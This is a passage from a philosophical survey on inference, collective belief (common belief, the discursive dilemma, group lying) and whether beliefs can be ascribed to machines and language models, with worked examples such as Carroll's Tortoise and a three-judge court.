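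Hartry Field suggests a bridge principle for credences instead. He turns Adams's rule into the norm that a person's uncertainty about the conclusion of a valid argument ought not to exceed the sum of her uncertainties about the premises. If the author is 0.99 confident of each of 100 claims, her uncertainties add up to 1, so she may have any credence in their conjunction. Like other norms based on probability, this one is too demanding if it covers entailments that nobody has noticed, but it seems reasonable for those a person recognises.

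Field's norm also explains why Beth cannot defend herself as the author does. If some propositions cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. At a threshold of 0.9, someone can therefore reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs only if it has at least ten members. Beth has only four: that the culprit was on the staff, that he was over six feet tall, that only the butler fits that description, and that the butler is innocent. She cannot reasonably be more than 0.75 confident of each of the four, so once Ada points out the conflict, Beth ought to become less sure of at least one of them.

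## What does reasoning change if the conclusion already followed?

When Ada reminded Beth that only the butler fitted the description, she was only pointing out what followed from things Beth already believed. This gave Beth a reason to change her mind, but it is not obvious how it could, since it gave her no new evidence about the murder.

A shorter inference makes the difficulty clearer. A few miles after the swerve, the driver sees a moose calf in the ditch, and this time she has a moment to think:

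1. There is a moose calf in the ditch.
2. If there is a moose calf in the ditch, its mother is nearby.
3. So its mother is nearby.

If belief is closed under entailment, the driver believed 3 as soon as she believed 1 and 2, so she learned nothing by deducing it. If belief is not closed, she could believe 1 and 2 without believing 3, and she needs something more to get from them to 3. An obvious candidate is the belief that 3 must be true if 1 and 2 are.

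### The Tortoise's extra premises

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), tells a story that shows why a further belief cannot always do this job. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a small piece of Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

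The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. The first three rounds go like this:

1. The Tortoise points out that it has not yet accepted C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does.
2. Achilles says that it must now accept Z. The Tortoise replies that it could still doubt D: "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true." It then accepts D as well.
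3. Achilles says that logic now leaves it no choice. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E: "If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true."

When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

Z already followed from A and B. If the Tortoise needed a further premise, C, to get from A and B to Z, it would need another to get from A, B and C to Z, and so on without end. So not every inference can depend on a premise of this kind, although the driver may well believe that 3 must be true if 1 and 2 are. An interpreter who explains her swerve by attributing unstated beliefs to her must likewise suppose that she can draw a conclusion from them, however many he attributes.

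### Changing one's view

Gilbert Harman distinguished implication, which is a relation between propositions, from inference, which is a change in what someone believes. Statements 1 and 2 imply 3 whether or not anyone thinks about them, but the driver infers 3 at a particular time. Harman (1984) points out that *modus ponens* has no exceptions as a principle of logic, whereas the corresponding rule of inference does, because sometimes people should give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. If the driver looks round and sees only flat, empty fields for a mile in every direction, she would do better to decide that this calf has lost its mother, or that it is a foal.

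Someone who notices a consequence of her beliefs should often do nothing about it, given Harman's advice not to clutter the mind. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) explains that this advice was part of Harman's argument in *Change in View* (1986) against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Dogramaci adds that a believer who notices a dull consequence can leave it alone, unlike a chess player, who has to move on every turn.

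The main objection is that this explains when the driver should accept 3 but not what happens when she does. Harman replied that people are simply disposed to treat some propositions as immediately implying others. This avoids Carroll's regress, since a disposition is not a premise. But people also habitually think one thing after another without inferring the second from the first, and the reply does not explain what makes the driver's habit different.

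Harman's principle about clutter applies only to explicit beliefs, since he thought that someone could have many implicit ones without clutter. He can therefore say that the driver already believed 3 implicitly, because it followed so easily from 1 and 2, and that the inference made her belief explicit. In that case, when she sees the empty fields, she gives up a belief rather than merely declining to draw a conclusion.

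### Seeing that the premises support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a depressive who regularly thinks "I am having so much fun" and then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from it. According to Boghossian, this is because the man does not take his having fun to support the claim about suffering. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason.

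The condition would also explain why a mathematician should worry if her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist need not. They seem to take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. And it would explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, since an ordinary person cannot see that the axioms support it without the proof.

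This "taking" is hard to explain. If the driver takes 1 and 2 to support 3 by believing that they do, and uses this belief as a premise, she is in the same position as the Tortoise. If it is instead a background belief, Boghossian has to say how it differs from a premise. A premise is a belief on which the conclusion is based, but he was trying to explain what it is for a conclusion to be based on a belief. Children raise a further problem. A boy playing hide-and-seek may see his friend's bicycle against a tree and reason that the friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree. The boy probably has no beliefs about which propositions support which.

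Boghossian also considered whether taking the premises to support the conclusion could consist in following a rule. But suppose someone has a rule of answering emails at once. To follow it, it seems she must notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it, which is an inference. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody could ever begin. At the time, Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as something philosophers cannot analyse further. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, concluded that philosophers should drop the Taking Condition.

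McHugh and Way (2016) object in *Against the Taking Condition* that taking still seems to need either endless premises or an endless series of earlier inferences. In their example, a detective believes that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler used it. He would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would need its own taking. McHugh and Way allow that an intuition might avoid this problem, since intuitions may not need support, but they do not see how an intuition would get anyone to draw the conclusion.

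Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answers both parts of the objection. In basic cases, people don't have to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because it just strikes them as obvious. They also don't need a second inference to act on this impression, just as a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right can be guided by that intention without inferring anything from it. When the driver infers 3 too quickly to notice the impression, Boghossian says she has it tacitly, much as people still use the rules for unlocking a phone after they stop thinking about them.

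The tennis player's intention is a general "if" that can guide him without a further inference. Premise 2 has the same form: if there is a calf, the mother is nearby. It is therefore unclear why the driver's belief in 2 could not lead her directly from believing there is a calf to believing the mother is nearby, without her also taking 1 and 2 to support 3.

Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, similarly objects that if two beliefs could push someone into a third without any reasoning, adding another mental state to the causes might only strengthen the push. He suggests that taking is part of drawing the conclusion. When the driver concludes that the mother is nearby, she thereby commits herself to the claim that 1 and 2 support this conclusion. On this account, taking is not an earlier state, so there is no need to explain how it leads her to the conclusion.

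This change keeps what is most plausible in Boghossian's view. It would be very odd for the driver to say, "There's a calf, and if there's a calf its mother is nearby, so its mother is nearby, but that's no reason to think so." Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, thinks a good account of inference has to explain this oddity but doesn't have to meet the Taking Condition. McHugh and Way reply that the explanation need not involve taking. It would be enough if people could not infer a conclusion while thinking that their premises fail to support it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the condition, arguing that it cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge we think we get by inference.

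According to Boghossian, the driver gains a new belief when she infers 3. Just before that, she is only disposed to believe it, because she would see at once that 1 and 2 support it if she considered the matter. A first-year student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic neither believes Fermat's Last Theorem nor is disposed to believe it, because considering the theorem would not show her that it follows from the axioms. Boghossian also denies that machines infer anything in his sense, because we hold their designers or users responsible for the results. His denial would also cover the reasoning that language models write out.

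### Following a rule

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome accepts and develops the idea that inference consists in following a rule. On his account, the driver brings the contents of 1 and 2 to mind and applies the rule of deriving "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Following the rule has to seem right to her, but she need not be able to state it. Since the rule is not a premise, she can use it without first adding it to her list, as the Tortoise demanded. Broome contrasts this with what he calls the jogging model, in which people only call the premises to mind and an automatic process supplies the conclusion. He thinks the driver is active all the way to the conclusion.

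The driver can also reason with intentions. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras, 2022), which builds on Broome's account, gives a rule for this. Under the rule, someone who intends an end and believes that it requires a certain means can form an intention to take that means. The driver might reason, "I shall keep clear of the mother. To do that I'll have to slow down. So I shall slow down." The word "shall" marks the first and last thoughts as intentions, not predictions.

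Boghossian's example of the emails is also an objection to Broome. If the driver has to work out what her rule requires, she needs another inference. If she is merely disposed to believe things like 3 after thinking things like 1 and 2, the rule does not seem to guide her, though it was supposed to explain why she has the disposition. Broome answers that following a rule involves both a disposition and a sense that what one is doing is right, which one is open to correcting. If the driver noticed that the animal was a foal, for example, concluding that a moose was nearby would no longer seem right to her.

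This separates her from the depressive, as long as the suffering does not seem to him to follow from the fun. But the account then depends heavily on what it is for a conclusion to "seem right", which sounds rather like what Boghossian calls taking. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris objects to rule-following accounts in general. He argues that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence, and he doubts that following a rule can provide this.

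Broome describes the conclusion as a new attitude the reasoner acquires. On this view, the driver is disposed to believe 3 before the inference but does not yet believe it. But the rule does not show how far such dispositions extend. Mina could reach the end of her puzzle by applying the same rule a thousand times, so an interpreter would also need something like Bjerring and Skipper's limit on the number of steps.

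### Bringing information together

Robert Stalnaker and others who hold that one mind can keep its beliefs in separate bodies accept the other side of the dilemma. If 1 and 2 belong to the same body of belief, the driver has already ruled out every world where the mother is far away, so she believes 3 and has nothing to infer. But she may have only just seen the calf, and have learnt years ago from a television programme that moose stay close to their young. She then holds the beliefs that together entail 3, but in separate bodies, and reasoning combines them.

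On this account, Carroll's regress never starts. There is no world where A and B are true and Z is false, so if the Tortoise accepts A and B in one body of belief, it has no possibility left to rule out. Stalnaker would say the Tortoise may still not realise that the sentence "Z" expresses a truth.

The main objection to Stalnaker's view is still the case of a chess player looking for a checkmate, who sees the whole board and knows the rules but has to reason to find it. Stalnaker's defenders have to say that the player cannot yet use some piece of information, which is hard to believe.

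Another difficulty is that information can come together without any reasoning. Suppose a road sign showing a cow moose beside her calf reminds the driver of the programme. She now has both pieces of information in one place, so she believes that the mother is nearby. A defender could reply that how they came together doesn't matter, as long as she now slows down. That seems right if we only want to predict what she will do. But if we want to know whether she has drawn a conclusion well or badly, it matters whether she reasoned or was merely reminded.

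Whether she believes 3 just before the inference therefore depends on whether she holds the premises in the same body of belief. If she does, she already believes 3. If she holds them in separate bodies, and neither entails 3 by itself, she does not believe 3 on Lewis's way of counting, though she would if she combined the two.

### When several conclusions are open

All of these accounts start from a conclusion that follows from the premises, but people also reason to conclusions that don't follow. Dietrich and Staras discuss a traveller who intends to visit Venice and believes that boat and train are the only ways to get there and are equally good. She can reason to an intention to take the boat or to an intention to take the train, and since her attitudes permit either intention, neither follows from them.

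The driver faces the same kind of choice when she comes to a fork, if the coast road and the forest road are equally good and the only ways home. Dietrich and Staras represent such reasoning by a rule with a set of premises P and a set of possible conclusions K. If C is the set of attitudes she has now, the rule works as follows:

If C contains everything in P and nothing in K, she can add any one member of K to C.

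Here P contains her intention to get home and her beliefs about the roads, and K contains the two possible intentions. The rule has two possible results because K has two members, whereas a rule with only one member in K is an ordinary rule of Broome's kind.

Broome's account seems to let her reason first to one intention and then, from the same premises, to the other. Dietrich and Staras consider several ways to prevent this. In the one they think may be closest to Broome's view, she keeps in mind that she already intends to take the coast road, and it no longer seems right to conclude that she will take the forest road.

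Someone could object that she reasons only to a broad intention, to take one road or the other, and that habit or chance determines which one she takes. Dietrich and Staras agree that this often happens, but they think people also reason directly to a specific intention. They doubt that she has to form the broad intention at all, since intending to take the coast road is enough to get her onto one of the two roads.

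They distinguish reasoning *in* attitudes, which is how the driver forms an intention, from reasoning *about* attitudes, which is how an observer works out what she intends. An observer might think, "She believes she ought to slow down, so she intends to." This inference is good only if her attitudes are already as they should be. If she has not yet reasoned from what she ought to do to what she will do, his conclusion is false even though his premise is true. At the fork, he cannot work out which road she intends to take, even if he assumes that she is perfectly rational. Before she chooses, she has not formed an intention to take either the coast road or the forest road, and even if he knew all her beliefs and aims, he could work out only that she ought to take one of them.

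## What does a group believe that no member has said?

Newspapers report that a court thinks a builder broke his contract, or that the markets expect a close election, much as they report what one person thinks. It is less clear who is supposed to have these beliefs, and a group can seem to believe things that no member has ever said. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, argues that such reports can mean three different things:

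- An aggregate belief is a summary of the members' beliefs under some rule, such as majority.
- A common belief is one that all the members hold, believe that they all hold, and so on without end.
- A corporate belief belongs to the group itself, as an agent that has aims and acts on its beliefs to pursue them.

Left-handed people may have the aggregate belief that most scissors are badly made, although they have never met or acted together. A state can act on a corporate belief that its intelligence service has formed and most citizens have never thought about.

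Even an aggregate belief can be one that nobody has stated. In the 2012 Iowa election market, traders could buy a ticket that paid $1 if Obama won. Suppose the ticket sells for 60 cents. Anyone whose credence in his winning is above 0.6 expects to gain by buying it, and anyone whose credence is lower expects to gain by selling, so List treats the price as the market's credence. That price also determines what a ticket on his losing should cost, even before anyone has offered one. If it sold for 35 cents, a trader could buy both tickets for 95 cents and be certain of getting $1 back, so buyers would soon push the price up to about 40 cents. List regards this coherence as a by-product of traders trying to make money. Opinion polls have nothing similar to keep them coherent.

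### What everyone takes for granted

Call the couple with the spare key Rosa and Tim, and suppose that they hid it together under the blue flowerpot. Their common belief about it starts like this:

1. Rosa and Tim each believe that the key is under the blue pot.
2. Each believes that the other believes this.
3. Rosa believes that Tim believes that she believes it, and Tim believes the same about her.

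At the fourth level, Rosa believes that Tim believes that Rosa believes that Tim believes that the key is under the pot. That sentence is already hard to follow, and nobody could state the whole series, because it has no end. If Rosa and Tim have a common belief, nearly all of it must be unstated.

A fixed-point definition avoids listing the levels. Write Ep for "everyone in the group believes p" and Cp for "the group has a common belief that p". Then:

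Cp if and only if E(p ∧ Cp)

Rosa and Tim have a common belief that the key is under the pot when each believes both that it is there and that they have this common belief. The definition looks circular because it uses common belief to define common belief. The standard logic, set out in Lorini and Rapion's *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective* (2022), therefore adds an induction rule. If a situation guarantees that everyone believes p and believes that they are in that situation, it also guarantees a common belief that p. Rosa and Tim were in such a situation when they stood over the flowerpot looking at each other.

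List illustrates the importance of common belief with an example from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. Two divisions of an army are on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. If the first general sends a plan and it arrives, both know the plan, but the first doesn't know that it arrived. If the second sends a confirmation, he doesn't know whether that arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of belief, but no number of messages adds all the levels that common belief requires, so the generals never attack.

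This result depends on the generals' insistence on certainty. Two friends who arrange by text message to meet in a café never reach the end of the series either, but they turn up because they are confident enough. The example does show the value of a public event, since the generals could have solved their problem by meeting in the same tent for a minute. List cites Michael Chwe's idea that many ceremonies serve this purpose. Guests at a wedding, for example, see the couple marry and also see that the other guests are watching.

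Common belief also helps to explain what speakers leave out. Rosa can text Tim that the key is "in the usual place" because they both take for granted which place that is. Now suppose she moves the key under the red pot, and Tim sees her from the window without her noticing. They both believe the key is there, but Rosa would no longer leave this unsaid, because she thinks Tim doesn't know. If she did text "the usual place", he would have to wonder which pot she meant. Stalnaker calls what speakers jointly take for granted their common ground, which normally includes the size of moose.

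### How the levels depend on closure

Let s be the fact that Rosa and Tim watched each other hide the key. They might get from s to the higher levels like this:

1. Each believes s.
2. Each believes that if s is true, they both believe that the key is under the pot.
3. So each believes that they both believe that the key is under the pot.
4. Each believes that the other has also reached step 3.
5. So each believes that they both believe that they both believe it.

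Step 3 follows only if their beliefs are closed under *modus ponens*. Step 4 also requires each to believe that the other has drawn the conclusion. Every later level needs both assumptions again. The standard logic makes both, because its agents believe whatever follows by *modus ponens* from their beliefs, as well as every theorem of the logic, including the theorems about one another. Real couples are more like Mina with her thousand conditionals. They could take any one of the steps, but they will stop after a few.

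Without closure, the two definitions of common belief are not equivalent. Suppose Rosa and Tim each hold every belief in the endless hierarchy but have never put them together, as Joe had not put Sarah's party together with his diary. They meet the hierarchy definition but not the fixed-point definition, which requires each of them to believe the conjunction that the key is under the pot and that they have a common belief about it. Aviad Heifetz proved in 1999 that in a logic with closure for single premises but not for conjunction, the fixed-point definition implies every level of the hierarchy, but the levels do not imply it. If we also drop closure for single premises, the fixed-point definition no longer implies the hierarchy, since someone could believe the conjunction without believing its parts.

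Lorini and Rapion offer a version of common belief that a finite mind could store. In their model, a group has an explicit common belief that p when every member has both p and "we have an explicit common belief that p" in memory. Neither item has to be derived, so explicit common belief does not require closure. The endless levels of belief about each other's beliefs follow from these two items, but only as implicit beliefs, which Lorini and Rapion assume to be closed under entailment.

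They also show that a group can have an implicit common belief that none of its members has stored. Suppose Rosa and Tim have each stored only that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday, the bakery is closed, and each rules out every possibility in which the other has stored anything different. In the model, they have an implicit common belief that the bakery is closed, although neither has drawn this conclusion. Whether they really believe it raises the same questions as the case of Joe's eggs. But if they both walk past the bakery without slowing and neither is surprised at the other, an interpreter has fairly good evidence that they do.

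### When members are wrong about one another

People's behavior can also suggest a common belief where there isn't one. List considers groups in which nobody accepts p, but everyone believes that everyone else accepts it, believes that everyone else believes this, and so on. People in such a group may behave just as they would if they all accepted p.

Social psychologists study a closely related condition, pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their private attitudes differ from those of others even though they all behave alike. List cites research by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) on American campuses, where students believed others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were. Heavy drinking may therefore continue at parties where many guests dislike it. List also cites a survey which suggested that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how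 many other whites supported racial segregation.

Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour faces a serious problem when people hide what they think. Suppose everyone at a Moscow factory in 1937 thinks the purges are wrong, but each worker applauds them at a meeting because he thinks his colleagues approve. A visitor who hears the applause will probably conclude that the workers support the purges and that each knows the others do. Asking the workers in public will not help, because they have the same reason to lie as they had to applaud.

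Private interviews would be better evidence. Another test is how the group reacts when someone publicly admits to not sharing the attitude. List expects a falsely attributed common attitude to be more fragile than a genuine one, since a few such admissions may be enough to destroy it. If the workers really did support the purges, a single dissenter would be arrested without weakening that support. List connects this with Gerry Mackie's study of how foot-binding ended in China. Parents formed associations and publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie considered the associations the crucial innovation. Because the pledges were public, each family could see that others had given up the practice too.

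### Three judges and a verdict

The workers' beliefs about each other are false but consistent. A group can also reach an inconsistent position when no member has made a mistake in logic. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder is liable for a leaking roof:

- p: he had a contract to mend the roof.
- q: he failed to mend it.
- r: he is liable.

They all agree that r is true exactly when p and q both are.

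| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's opinions are consistent and closed under entailment, but the majority's opinions are neither. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) treats it as one case of a wider "discursive dilemma", which he thinks will arise for any group that professes to have purposes.

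List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the conjunction of those propositions, and the negations of all three. Each person's judgements are complete (she accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent and closed under entailment. No rule for turning the members' judgements into the group's can meet all of these conditions:

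- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of such judgements that the members might have.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are complete, consistent and closed under entailment.

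The three judges illustrate why. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a proposition can matter, and every proposition must need the same number. Here p, q and "not r" have two votes each, and r has one.

1. If two votes are enough, the court accepts p, q and "not r", which is inconsistent.
2. If two votes are not enough, the court does not accept p. By completeness it accepts "not p", which has only one vote.
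3. One vote must then be enough, so the court also accepts r. But r entails p, so this is inconsistent too.

A court can avoid the problem by giving up any one of the conditions. It could let Judge 1 decide everything, which violates anonymity. It could accept only what all three judges accept, but then it would have no view on p, q or r. It could also keep majority voting and accept that it gives consistent results only for some combinations of votes. For example, if Judge 3 had voted no on everything, the majority would have accepted p and rejected q and r, which is consistent.

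The usual solution is to give up systematicity and treat some propositions as premises. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and q, and the court derives r from the results. It finds the builder liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on r. The court finds him not liable and takes no position on whether he had a contract or whether he failed to mend the roof.

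The procedure affects what the court believes before it votes on a question. Suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure and has just announced its votes on p and q. The clerk can write an order for damages without asking the judges anything more, and the court will enforce it. The court therefore seems to believe r, although nobody has said so and most of the judges would deny r if asked for their own opinion. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the court has no belief about r until the judges vote on it. When they reject r, the court acquires a different unstated belief, that the defendant either had no contract or mended the roof, but it has no view about which.

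But even the premise-based court does not believe everything that follows from its findings. Suppose a law that nobody in court has heard of requires anyone liable for a leaking roof to notify the council. The court's findings and this law together entail that the builder must notify the council, but the court has no procedure that would bring this up, and nothing it does depends on it. Like Joe, the court will probably form the belief only when someone raises the question.

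Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, gives a more extreme example. In a factory, 100 people each watch all 100 tests of a batch of pencil sharpeners, which is safe exactly when it passes every test. Each checker comes to believe that the batch passed 99 particular tests, and the test left out is different for each checker. No checker believes that the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 checkers believe that the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks it is right to say that the group believes the batch is safe. This seems right if each checker just blinked during one test. It is less convincing if each checker saw something go wrong that the other 99 missed, because the group would then be ignoring 100 separate warnings.

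Pettigrew does not think groups should always reason from premises. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally read as a claim about how many Russians thought so, and their reasons don't affect whether the claim is true.

### Commitments and their consequences

According to Margaret Gilbert, a group can believe something that its members do not, because its beliefs depend on what they have agreed to. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, illustrates Gilbert's arguments with Bahar and nine friends who want to go camping. Suppose each of them privately thinks that Banff is the best place, but none has said so. If someone asked Bahar where they were going, she would say that they hadn't decided. Gilbert concludes that all the members can have a belief that the group does not. The group can also have a belief that none of the members has, for example if Banff is nobody's favourite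 but is the only place everyone can tolerate.

On Gilbert's account, a group believes p when its members are jointly committed to believing p "as a body". The friends become committed when they openly express their readiness to let "Banff is the best place" stand as the group's view, and everyone knows that the others have done so. They are then answerable to one another, so if Bahar told a park ranger that the group preferred Jasper, the others could reasonably complain.

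We can use such complaints to test whether a commitment covers consequences nobody mentioned. Suppose the friends have also agreed not to drive after dark. The journey takes four hours and the sun sets at eight, so they must leave by four, but nobody has said this. If Bahar is still looking for her boots at half past four and says there is plenty of time, her friends can fairly reply that they all agreed not to drive after dark, so the commitment seems to cover leaving by four. If working out the departure time had taken an hour with maps and tide tables, she could fairly answer that she had never agreed to leave by then, and ask the others to reconsider driving at night.

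The friends may be committed even to the easy consequence without believing it, just as Ada could hold Beth to the claim that the butler was guilty before Beth believed it.

Commonplace beliefs are harder for Gilbert's account to explain. Nobody said that tents keep off rain or that there is ground to put them on, so the friends seem to have made no joint commitment about either, yet the group relies on both. Lauffer (2022) bases an objection on this in *On group background beliefs*, arguing that if an agent's evidence justifies a belief only given her background beliefs, and a group believes only what its members have jointly accepted, then even the most typical group beliefs are not justified.

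One reply is that a group believes what its members would accept as well as what they have accepted. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* describes a similar view about reasons, on which a group has a reason if its members jointly accept it as the group's or would do so. The reply counts the belief about tents as the group's, but it also counts conclusions that the friends would accept only after somebody had done the sums for them. It therefore blurs the difference between having a belief and being disposed to form one.

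### Do groups believe things or only accept them?

Deborah Tollefsen, in *Organizations as True Believers* (2002), defends group belief without appealing to agreements among the members. Her argument is roughly:

1. To be a believer is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.
2. We can reliably explain and predict the behaviour of some groups in this way.
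3. So some groups are believers.

When petrol prices rise, for example, we can predict that the car manufacturer Ford will cut the prices of its largest vehicles, because it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy them. On this approach, we can also credit Ford with commonplace beliefs, such as the belief that cars need fuel, whether or not its directors have ever discussed them.

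The first premise is Dennett's view of belief, which many philosophers reject. The second is also open to doubt, because we may be predicting what Ford's executives will do. But the members' beliefs are not always enough to predict what a group will do, as the court shows. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about r would expect the builder to win, but under the premise-based procedure he loses. A critic can correctly reply that we can predict the verdict from the judges' votes on p and q and the procedure, without attributing any belief to the court. But Dennett's Martian could also predict what Mrs Gardner's husband will do from the positions of particles, and few people conclude that he has no beliefs.

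We still treat people as agents when they behave quite irrationally, but List thinks that anyone who claims a group is an agent has to show it. A stampede does not count as an agent, because its members' panic explains its behaviour better. Pettit, in *How to tell if a group is an agent*, argues that in practice we can establish that a group is an agent only from how it deals with others, and that the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments. Ford meets this standard, unlike left-handed people as a group.

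A different objection is that groups accept propositions without believing them. To accept something is to adopt it as a basis for action, which people can do at will and for practical reasons. In Shokri's example, two chess players have no spare white queen when a pawn reaches the far side of the board. They agree to treat a captured black queen as white for the rest of the game, but neither believes that it is white. If a group can adopt a view just by agreeing to it, the view looks more like this kind of acceptance than like belief.

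Jennifer Lackey argues that this difference matters because groups can lie. In a case that Oxford University Press (2014) published on its blog, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that it does neither. On a joint acceptance account, the company then believes its own advertisements, so it is not lying. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that such cases are not decisive. An interpretationist at least has a way to tell whether the company is lying. A company that believed smoking was harmless would gladly let its scientists publish their results, so if Philip Morris suppressed them, we would have reason to think it believed the opposite of what it said.

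Lackey's own account, which gives members' beliefs a larger role, is that a group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its members believe p and adding together the bases of their beliefs does not yield a substantively incoherent set. This implies that Philip Morris believes that smoking is dangerous. It also implies that a group has most of its members' commonplace beliefs, since nearly all the members hold them for much the same reasons. But even if the court sends bailiffs to collect the damages, it does not believe that the builder is liable unless Judge 1 alone counts as a significant percentage of its members.

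Against Lackey's account, Pettigrew argues that a group can believe something even when its members' reasons for it conflict. Suppose half the scientists in a field believe a theory because they think it is simpler than its rival and that simplicity matters most. The other half believe it because they think it is less simple but explains more, and that explanatory power matters most. Their reasons contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the community does not believe the theory. Yet it teaches the theory, funds research that is worthwhile only if the theory is true, and hires people with the mathematical skills to work on it. The natural explanation is that the community believes the theory.

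Pluralistic ignorance is also a problem for Lackey's account. If the members of a committee all privately oppose the purges for the same reason, but each votes for arrests because he thinks the others favour them, the account implies that the committee opposes the purges. That belief would be a poor guide to the arrests the committee will order.

Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. On his view, if we say that the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most workers are. Anyone who agrees with Quinton has to explain why a group sometimes seems to believe something that its members do not. *Group Belief: Defending a Minimal Version of Summativism* argues that in these cases the group accepts the view without believing it, partly because a group can decide to adopt a view, but nobody can choose what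 to believe. On this account, the court accepts that the builder is liable but does not believe it.

This reply works well for compromises such as Banff, where the friends were looking for something they could all accept. It is less convincing for the court, because once the court had voted on the contract and the roof, its procedure allowed only one verdict. It could have reached a different verdict only by changing its procedure or its view on a premise.

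Shokri's own proposal is that a group believes p when a sufficient majority of its members believe that p is true given some considerations based on the group, and also believe that the majority believe this. Judges 2 and 3 think that the builder is not liable, but they can both believe that he is liable given what the court has found. The court's belief would then depend on what the judges believe. But the court would not have this belief until most of the judges had thought about what their findings implied and assumed that their colleagues had too, and the clerk can write out the order before then.

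Pettigrew recommends that we stop reporting what groups believe, because such reports can mean so many things. In many cases we would lose little by following this advice. A reporter could write that the court ordered the builder to pay because it found that he had a contract and had not mended the roof. The reporter could add that two of the three judges thought he owed nothing.

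## When does the intentional stance fit an artificial agent?

We can report what a court's judges believe instead of saying what the court believes, but a computer program has no members with beliefs of their own, so anyone who wants to avoid attributing beliefs to it has to describe how it works. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand how the machine is organised, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

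McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat, which he said could believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and called the attribution legitimate but not useful. John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false.

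Attributing beliefs to a thermostat looks doubtful even by McCarthy's own standard. If we learn that Rosa thinks the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain to Tim, but all we can expect of a thermostat that "thinks" so is that it will turn on the heating.

Now suppose the driver's car has a program that brakes for large animals. Saying that the program believes there is a large animal ahead is useful because it explains to a passenger why the car stopped. If the car stopped for a paper moose, it also gives an engineer reason to check the camera rather than the brakes. But saying this of the program conveys much less than saying it of the driver, who could also photograph the moose, warn other drivers or wonder where its calf was. The program brakes for a moose and not for a golf ball, but nothing else it does depends on which of them is larger.

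We therefore learn more by attributing a belief to a system that can use the same information in many ways. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use a piece of information in many more ways than the braking program can.

### How a language model produces text

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The driver swerved to avoid the", it first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Then, in each of many layers of calculation, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's list based on the tokens before it. For example, after "The golfer took out her", the list for "driver" can reflect that this driver is a golf club. From the final lists, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, such as 0.2 for "deer" and 0.01 for "moose" in the first example. The program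 picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages in making a chatbot. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in text that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of answers.

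### The case for machine belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that we can find out that ChatGPT has beliefs by talking to it. The relevant part of their argument is roughly this:

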